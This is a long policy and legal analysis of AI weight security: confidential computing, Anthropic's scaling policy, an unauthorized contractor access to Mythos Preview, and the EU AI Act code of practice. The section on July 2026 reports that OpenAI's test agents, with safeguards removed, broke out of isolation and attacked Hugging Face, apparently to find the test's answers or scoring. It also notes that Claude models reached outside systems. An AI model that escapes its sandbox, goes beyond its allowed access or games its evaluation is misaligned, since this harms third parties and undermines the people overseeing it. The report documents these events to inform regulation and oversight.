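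Running a model means multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the user's text. Ordinary chips can only do this with unencrypted weights, so the server decrypts them when it loads the model. The weights stay readable in memory while the model runs, which for a popular model means around the clock on many machines. An attacker who takes over the operating system of one of these machines may be able to read the weights from memory without the decryption key.

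Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory that the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read. Before the chip receives the decryption key, it sends a signed statement of which software it has loaded. A separate key server compares this statement with the approved version and releases the key only if the two match. The weights are then readable only inside the protected area.

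The approved software may still contain a flaw that leaks the weights, and someone with physical access may be able to tamper with the chip or measure what it does. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The method works better for a finished model that runs the same program for months than for research, where engineers constantly change the code and someone would have to approve each new version.

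In February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing at every stage of a model's development. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the study as a candidate for its "moonshot" projects, which are meant to protect the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic chose two other projects. It may still use confidential computing at some stages, since the proposed study was about using it at every stage.

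One of the chosen projects deals with tampering. If an attacker changed a model after its training, the company might go on using it without noticing. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and began signing all text that passes between its models and its internal systems. By October 2026 this had caught one rare and harmless fault. The other project was a small trial of working on isolated networks.

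### What changed in 2026

Under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic includes ASL-3 protections in its own plans and says it will "maintain or improve" them. It lists protection at about RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry, and does not promise to reach that level by itself. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need this level of protection for models that could replace the scarce experts who can design new biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams.

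Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument partly applies to theft. If three companies hold equally dangerous models, a spy agency will target the least protected one, so heavy security spending by the other two does little for the public. The argument fails for a company whose model is well ahead of the rest, because a thief couldn't get an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic's policy covers that case with a promise to delay development if the company has a model that can automate research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

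Anthropic also dropped the fixed list of requirements that used to define ASL-3, which it had come to find "overly rigid". Security staff can now replace an outdated control without rewriting the policy, but outsiders no longer have a checklist to hold the company to. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

Anthropic now sets out its security targets in a separate roadmap. It wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems by July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to this goal, because it is building more of its own. It has also become more hopeful about isolated networks, which in May it doubted were feasible within one or two years. By October it had tested some of its work in prototypes and planned to run models for use in isolated environments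 "in the near future", though it had put little effort into the physical security these environments would need.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That is when it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, and it is before the July 2027 target for its own general improvements. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, and such forecasts are often too early, but the schedule leaves little room for delay.

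### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company considered too dangerous for general release. Tech Brew (2026) reported that just over 40 technology firms and other institutions received access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Other people gained access to Mythos on the same day. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, described a small group that collected information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel. The group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. It also helped that one member was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group used Mythos regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said that it was investigating possible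 access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave more detail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

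These are probably two descriptions of one event, since the dates fit and both involve contractors and a vendor's systems. The guessed address and the improperly obtained key could well have been used together to gain access, but nothing published confirms this.

Neither account involves a theft of the weights, and Anthropic says nobody took them. The intruders could ask the model questions until Anthropic closed the route. The limit on outgoing data did not stop them because they never needed to move the model.

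Still, the incident was more serious than ordinary free use. On the contractors' platform, Mythos ran without the filters that block answers about biological weapons. For about two weeks, unauthorized users had access to a powerful model without one of its main safeguards, which is part of what a thief would want from the weights. The model's training may still have made it refuse some requests, and Anthropic could cut the users off, but it could not rely on either protection with a stolen copy. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access only through an outside tip.

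### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, from the same month, reports that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

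Stopping work is better evidence of intent than a written promise, because the company loses time while its rivals continue. It also resembles Anthropic's old conditional policy, in which a new capability triggered stricter security. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided which work met them.

Nevo cited Google DeepMind's promise of SL2, which concerned much the same danger as ASL-3. But ASL-3 also covers organised crime and corporate espionage, so Anthropic promised more, though it is harder to tell whether it also delivered more.

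### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's security comes from Anthropic. Auditors have certified the company under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two general standards for information security. These audits test whether a company has suitable controls and follows its own procedures, and they would probably reveal a made-up security programme. They do not show that the controls would stop a crime syndicate from stealing the weights. Anthropic says that outside experts audited an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it gives no details of their findings.

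Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The review did not cover the security of the weights, but it suggests that a well-informed outsider may disagree with Anthropic's own assessment, which is a reason to want the same kind of review for security.

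Under its current policy, Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's oversight trust can also ask for a review. About once a year, a third party separately checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not assess the results.

Outside estimates of Anthropic's actual security level are rough. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about SL3, and unnamed sources gave the Financial Times a similar estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither estimate comes from a published test.

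*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably falls short even of ASL-3, which requires protection against corporate espionage teams. These would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also run the cloud services that offer Claude, so some of their staff may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights.

Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders. It could also argue that cloud staff with access to those machines are sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. That would probably satisfy the standard's wording, but the weights would still depend on the good behaviour of three companies that develop competing models.

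## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Anthropic decided for itself which attackers its safeguards should stop. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has given developers of the most capable models less freedom if they offer those models in Europe. The Act's main security rule, Article 55(1)(d) (reproduced by activeMind.legal), requires a developer to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

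Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that the protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate. It mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised access and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. The Act does not define "adequate", so most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice for developers.

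### Whom the duty binds

The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their harms could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach that number in about twelve days. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class. Their developers' newer flagship models presumably belong to it too.

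A developer based outside the EU has the same duty if it places its model on the EU market. In theory, it could protect its EU model well and a model for other markets badly, but CSET considers it unlikely that anyone would train separate models for different jurisdictions, given the cost.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives 2 August 2025 as the date the duty took effect. For models that were on the market before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's powers to enforce the duty began on 2 August 2026.

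### What signing the code does

The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025. Its security rules appear in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, in which independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider may rely on such a code to show that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose.

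Signing the code is useful to a company because it provides a list of measures that the Commission has already accepted as a suitable way to comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still find that the company carried them out badly. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code also complies with the Act. That seems too generous, because Article 55(2) attaches this presumption to harmonised standards, and the code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

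A developer that does not sign the code must still comply with Article 55. It has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which probably involves explaining why its defences are as good as those in the code. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. Refusing lets Meta propose its own security measures, but the company loses a ready-made way to defend them. Its freedom to choose those measures may be limited, because CSET expects the code to indicate how much depth and rigour the EU wants from all developers.

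### The Security Goal and the list of defences

Commitment 6 of the code covers security. Under Measure 6.1, a developer defines a Security Goal, which states the attackers its defences are intended to stop. The developer must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. Under Measure 6.2, it puts in place defences that meet the goal. It may phase them in as a model becomes more capable, and must keep them until it publishes or securely deletes the model's weights.

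Appendix 4 lists the defences in five groups. Each entry gives an objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying, and a measure for achieving it. A developer may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, for example by keeping its encryption keys in a different kind of secure hardware.

The general measures would suit almost any company. They include multifactor login, strong passwords, filters for suspicious emails, rules about USB sticks and regular software updates. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and guests must use a separate network.

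A second group of measures protects the weights, which the code calls parameters. The developer keeps a secure internal register of every device and location that holds a copy, and sets up alerts for when anyone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for an attacker to try them all.

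A thief can instead target a machine that has already decrypted the weights, so the code allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not store data permanently. It also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which gives developers some discretion, but signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. Under the code, only staff who need to be in a data centre may enter it, and developers regularly check for unauthorised people and devices.

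The interface measures cover the people and software that can access the weights while a model is in use. The developer must explicitly authorise each of them and check these permissions at least every six months. With an interval this long, an employee who changes teams in January could keep an unnecessary permission until July, whereas Anthropic's temporary permissions expire automatically. The developer also reviews the software for flaws and makes it harder to copy weights out, for example by limiting the rate of output.

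To guard against insiders, the code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, permission to read or change unreleased weights. Developers must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, run models in sandboxes (closed-off environments meant to stop models from copying themselves out), and check training data for signs of tampering.

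The last group of measures is meant to check whether the others work. It includes frequent simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, periodic tests of employees' integrity, and a team that responds to alarms. It also includes regular independent outside reviews, but only to make up for expertise the company lacks. A developer that trusts its own experts can therefore argue that it needs no outside review. The largest developers probably have the best security teams and so can make this argument most easily, but their models are also the most attractive to steal.

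The list does not match any single level on RAND's scale. For example, it includes confidential computing and integrity tests, which belong to SL4, but omits second-person approval of sensitive actions, which RAND expects at SL3.

### Which attackers a developer must consider

A developer writes its own Security Goal, but the goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and insider threats, because the code's glossary defines any list after the word "including" as a minimum.

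The code's glossary defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This is nearly identical to RAND's definition of an OC3 crime syndicate, with euros in place of dollars. Because the threat is defined by people and money, the required defence should rise as better AI tools let ten professionals do more.

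Insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers, planted industrial spies, models that copy themselves to outside systems, and accidental leaks. A Security Goal copied from Anthropic's ASL-3 standard would seem too narrow, since that standard excludes threats from people who have access to the weights or can request it. Anthropic may have set itself a broader goal for the AI Office.

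Neither definition mentions states, which can be covered only as "other expected threat actors". The minimum includes these actors too, so a developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to go after its weights should include that service in its goal. Given RAND's estimate of how many operations the leading cyber powers can run, a leading developer could hardly claim to expect no such attempt. But the developer makes the first judgement about what to expect, and the AI Office would have to challenge it.

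There are good reasons to leave this choice open. A model just above the 10^25 threshold may not interest a spy agency, and the Act requires measures to be proportionate to the risks. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and a rule that every company breaks is hard to enforce. Smaller developers also have less money for security. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* warned that, despite concessions to small companies, an earlier draft of the safety and security rules would still require significant staff and money and would make compliance harder for European providers.

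The EUR 1 million limit is harder to justify. A rival that would need hundreds of millions to train a comparable model has reason to spend far more than one million to steal an existing one. A well-funded corporate espionage team could therefore fall outside the code's definition even though it is not a state. The code would then cover it, like a state, only if the developer expected it to be a threat.

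### Why SL3 disappeared

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published four months before the final code, still used RAND's scale and proposed SL3 as the minimum.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | RAND SL3 or equivalent | The developer's Security Goal, with a minimum list of attackers |
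| Outside attackers | Well-resourced, motivated non-state groups | About ten professionals, several months, up to EUR 1 million |
| Insiders | People and AI systems | People and AI systems, plus accidental leaks |
| States | Higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5 | "Other expected threat actors" |
| What to protect | Weights, algorithmic insights, training data, training code | Models and physical infrastructure, with most specific measures about weights |

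The change in attackers is smaller than it looks, because the final code still covers the OC3 syndicates and insiders that SL3 should stop. The change in assets matters more. Oliver and colleagues wanted to protect anything critical to training a model, but a signatory to the final code can follow nearly all of Appendix 4 without doing anything specifically to protect its algorithmic insights, although some general measures, such as secure logins, will also protect those insights. Outsiders have also lost a common measure for comparing companies, because "SL3" means roughly the same thing for every company, whereas companies can define their Security Goals in different terms.

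METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for an imaginary developer, went through a similar change. In the version for the code's third draft, METR set SL3 as the minimum and called for SL4 or higher before the company built a model that could largely automate AI research, while acknowledging that nobody had yet developed the necessary measures. In the August 2025 version, METR kept SL3 only as an example that the code does not prescribe, and called for "SL3 (or higher)" for automated research. METR had also changed its definition of such a model, so the two requirements are not directly comparable, but the new version shows that a developer can now specify a lower security level for this kind of model.

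The final chapter does not explain why SL3 was dropped. Model providers had already asked for looser rules in their response to the second draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is now in the German parliament's lobbying register. They called the draft's security commitment overly prescriptive and preferred "outcome-based security goals". They wanted the measures on stored weights and on access to them deleted, arguing that existing law already protected weights as intellectual property. They also objected that "algorithmic insights" was unclear. The final code keeps versions of both sets of measures but drops the term "algorithmic insights".

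The third draft did not satisfy the industry either. Euronews (2025) reported that several lobby groups remained concerned, including CCIA, which represents technology companies.

Lobbying probably contributed to the change, but this evidence does not prove that lobbying caused the removal of SL3. The providers' passage on security does not mention SL3, and a required RAND level is arguably the kind of outcome-based goal they wanted. The drafters may also have been reluctant to base European rules on a report that an American research organisation can revise at any time. They did keep one reference to RAND in the instructions for reports to the AI Office. In that part of the report, a developer describes how far its defences align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's study.

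### When an open model overtakes a closed one

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief has little reason to steal the weaker model.

How long a leading model needs protection therefore depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. If a developer finishes training a leading closed model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, a four-month lag means an open model will match it around 1 July. The exemption will begin once an open model is better. The code would then require protection for about six months, long enough for a single check of access permissions. With a one-year lag, the period would be about fourteen months. A company whose new model is five months behind the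 leading models might be exempt on the day of release.

The exemption does little for a leading developer, which will probably be protecting its next model on the same systems by then. It helps companies further behind, including most European ones, by sparing them the cost of guarding models that are of little use to a thief. It also adjusts without amendments to the code. If open-weight developers fell behind or stopped publishing their best models, closed models would need protection for longer.

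Capability is harder to measure. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and the code does not specify whether it would be exempt from Commitment 6. The code is much more careful elsewhere, requiring, for example, that a developer compare two models' scores on relevant benchmarks and allow a safety margin for uncertainty before treating the newer model as no riskier than the older one. The exemption has no such test, but it does require a comparison of individual versions, so a version with extra training may need protection even if the basic version does not.

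The exemption is also broader than its reasoning justifies. Nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than a free one, but an attacker may well want to plant a backdoor in it if thousands of companies use it. Commitment 6 does not require exempt developers to guard against that either.

A developer may still have to protect a model under the Act after an open model has overtaken it, because Article 55(1)(d) contains no exemption for such cases. The developer could argue that very little protection is then "adequate". This argument is strong for theft but weak for tampering.

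### One measure against sabotage

Commitment 6 covers the risks of "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The code lists sabotage among the insider threats and includes one measure specifically against it, checking training data for tampering. That check will not detect changes to the training code or the finished weights, and it does not protect a data centre's power supply from attack.

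In the code's defence, many measures against thieves also keep saboteurs out. An attacker who cannot log in can neither copy the weights nor change them, and the background checks cover staff who could do either. The code is also limited to systemic risks, meaning widespread harms that stem from a model's advanced capabilities. A data centre outage costs its owner money and may seriously inconvenience customers, but it does not give anyone a dangerous model. Rules on keeping services running fit better in general cybersecurity laws such as NIS2.

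This defence is more convincing for outages than for tampering. Companies build many products on the same model, so a backdoor could reach all of them, which is close to how the Act describes systemic risk. Encryption and a register of copies would not alert a developer if someone with valid access changed the weights. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights could, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Appendix 4 lists neither this check nor anything like Anthropic's prototype for detecting tampering.

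Article 15 of the Act mentions data poisoning, but it applies to high-risk AI systems rather than to general-purpose models as such. Developers may do more than the code requires. METR, for instance, added a separate category for models capable of sabotaging their developer's work, with limited permissions for AI agents and regular searches of code and training data.

### What the AI Office learns

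A developer must write a Model Report for the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The developer states its Security Goal in the report, describes all its security measures and explains how they meet the goal. The developer also justifies any departure from Appendix 4 and attaches available reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It also outlines new security measures for the versions it plans to develop over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

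The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report need not describe the security measures, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the developer protects it. A developer must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

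This schedule depends on a release, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal research may never have to file a Model Report on it, even though that model could be the most valuable one to steal. The AI Office might still learn something about it, because the developer must describe in its reports on other models how it plans to use AI in its next round of development.

The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions unless national security laws that apply to the developer require them. These include laws from outside Europe, so American or Chinese secrecy rules can also keep information from the AI Office. A company's own preference for secrecy does not justify a redaction. But a company that gets help from its government against foreign spies may have to keep that help secret. The AI Office could then learn least about defences against states, where its own expertise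 is probably weakest.

The public will see much less, because developers publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken their defences or reveal commercial secrets. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders little to examine. Secrecy is easier to justify for security measures than for most of the report, because attackers would also read the published version.

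The unredacted reports are themselves worth stealing. A spy could learn from a Security Goal which attackers a company has not prepared for, and could find gaps more easily with a full list of its defences. A report may also describe new model designs that greatly improve efficiency, or new ways of making models more capable. These are algorithmic insights, which the third draft of the code listed among the assets to protect but the final code does not. They also go in the interim report, so the AI Office may receive them before the description of the defences. On request, it can obtain a detailed description of the model's architecture, which would help someone who had already stolen the weights.

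Article 78 of the Act is meant to protect this information. Authorities must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, and must request only what they strictly need, guard it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. Developers can also limit the damage from a leak by leaving out exact settings and storage locations, since under the code they need only describe their defences and can keep the register of copies in-house.

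Still, Article 78 binds only people who handle the information lawfully. A spy who gets into the AI Office's files could read about every leading developer that reports to it, which makes the office a more attractive target than most of the companies it supervises. The code requires only that developers send reports through a public link or a "sufficiently secure channel", and the AI Office decides what is sufficient.

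## The Hugging Face breach and the first EU enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Within weeks the European Commission began using its new powers over AI developers, and by November it was questioning OpenAI about incidents of this kind. The rules fit the case awkwardly because OpenAI's own models breached another company's platform, and nobody stole anything from OpenAI.

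### What happened in July 2026

EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more advanced, unreleased model. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing dangerous things, because they would have hidden the full extent of the models' abilities. It described the test environment as highly isolated, but the agents reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems.

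Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July and reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. The attack did not affect the other models, datasets, apps and software packages that customers use. In an investigation published in August, METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test and found that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' aim is less certain. Hardwareluxx reports that they were looking for the solutions to their test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Either way, they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had set, in a way it had not intended.

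Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). On 20 July, about eleven days after the incident began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. It disclosed this the next day.

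Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes these cases to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, that gave the models an internet connection they should not have had.

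### An intruder that no person directed

The EU's hacking directive requires intent, and OpenAI's engineers intended only to run a test. The directive also makes a company liable if poor supervision allows a person under its authority to commit an offence for the company's benefit. But an AI agent is not a person, and OpenAI hardly benefited.

A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk when it removed the safeguards. Some national laws treat that as a form of intent, so whether the conduct counts as intentional may differ between member states. But OpenAI had tried to isolate the test, which makes its conduct look more like carelessness than intent.

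Trade secret law is somewhat more flexible, because the EU directive also allows damages against an infringer that did not know it was infringing but should have. If the agents had copied confidential material, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen it. But it would first have to persuade a court to treat the agents' acts as OpenAI's own, a question the directive's drafters had no reason to consider.

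Punishing an agent would also achieve nothing, since it has no career or liberty to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the developer. The AI Act is better suited to this because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not anybody intends harm. The security rules in Commitment 6 of the code are less useful here because the agents apparently neither stole a model nor copied themselves out of the developer's systems. A developer could fully protect its weights and still let its agents attack someone else.

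### The reporting deadlines

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

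The Act does not set a reporting deadline in days, but Measure 9.3 of the code of practice does. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, a developer that has signed the code must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Measure 9.2 covers what a report contains, such as the chain of events and the developer's response. These reports are separate from any that NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act may require.

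OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, so its initial report was due by 25 July. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI therefore appears to have met the first deadline, if its notification contained what Measure 9.2 requires. For an initial report on 21 July, the first update would be due by 18 August. If the developer resolved the incident on 1 September, the final report would be due by 31 October.

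The five-day deadline starts when the developer finds out about the incident. This is fairer than starting it with the attack, since the deadline would then have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. However, a developer that never checks its logs never has to report. Anthropic found its three cases only because it went looking. The same weakness applies to stolen weights, since the deadline does not start if the developer never notices that they were copied.

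### Whether OpenAI had to report

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Lawfare, October 2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis doubts that the Hugging Face incident was reportable.

The disagreement is possible because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Agent Liability EU, a compliance site, summarises the definition in Article 3(49). An incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

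- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which under the Act's full wording must also be irreversible
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. The platform is important to AI developers and could perhaps count as critical infrastructure, but there is no sign of irreversible disruption. The third outcome might apply if the agents exposed personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

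The remaining question is whether the breach caused serious harm to property. The victim of a break-in has to spend money to investigate and rebuild its systems, but it is not obvious that this counts as serious harm. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, a different category under the Act, lists the importance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent as factors, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Hugging Face's production systems were important, but the damage was probably temporary, so a duty to report is arguable but not clear.

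The Act's definition does not list cybersecurity breaches, but the code's five-day deadline covers them, so a signatory has promised to report some incidents that the Act may not require it to report. The code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition. A signatory that ignored the promise would find it harder to use the code to show compliance, but a company that never signed could rely on the narrower definition.

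The next incident could easily fall outside it. If the agents had escaped, looked around another company's network and left without damaging anything, none of the four outcomes would have occurred. The failure in the developer's safeguards would have been just as serious, and a regulator would want to know about it, but whether the developer must report it depends partly on what the agents happen to do after they escape.

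Whether the Act applies may also depend on which model escapes. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued more strongly that the Act did not yet apply.

A second OpenAI incident shows that the uncertainty affects what companies do. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the lack of a formal report as a failure to follow the rules, but noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

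### Tests before release

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable to the summer's incidents, but that a Commission official told Euronews it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also notes that lawyers dispute the Act's scope.

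The exemption is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it covers testing before release and that model was already on the market. For the unreleased model, the Commission could argue that an attack on a real company amounts to testing in real-world conditions. That reading seems strained, since the Act uses the phrase for planned trials and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents away from the outside world.

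The Commission's better argument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling and using a model. Including development would mean little if nothing that happened before release counted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could reply that a general duty does not override a specific exemption, and that it has no duties for a model until it offers that model in Europe.

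If the exemption applies, the duty to secure a model under Article 55 may not begin until the model is released. An unreleased model could then go months without that legal protection, during the period when a thief would gain most from stealing it.

### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office had said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, but it moved to formal requests within the month.

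Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in these matters, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. 29 August was a Saturday, and a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on 26 August.

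"More than 30" is a fair count of the companies that received requests of any kind, but it is probably too high for the security questions. The spokesman quoted by Borak said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were asked about safety, security and training. Mondaq, however, reports that the requests to more than 30 companies covered copyright and unpublished summaries of their training data. It describes the safety and security requests as a separate set, whose recipients the Commission has not named. Mätzler likewise reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

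The Commission has not published the questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked directly about model theft. The closest description, from Mondaq, mentions protecting models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". That would include break-ins at data centres, insiders who take weights and models that copy themselves elsewhere. The requests also covered outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, emphasised both subjects when she described the requests in November. By then, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, every company had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

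### Questions about the incidents

It is less clear when the Commission first formally asked about the summer's incidents. *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also place the first contact about the incidents in October.

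According to Virkkunen, the Commission made a general request in August and sent specific questions to the two companies on Friday 6 November. In October she described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. Some of the October reports may therefore have presented the August requests as new, or the Commission may have approached the companies less formally before writing in November. KultureGeek's count of two requests to each company fits Virkkunen's account.

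In its more pointed November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

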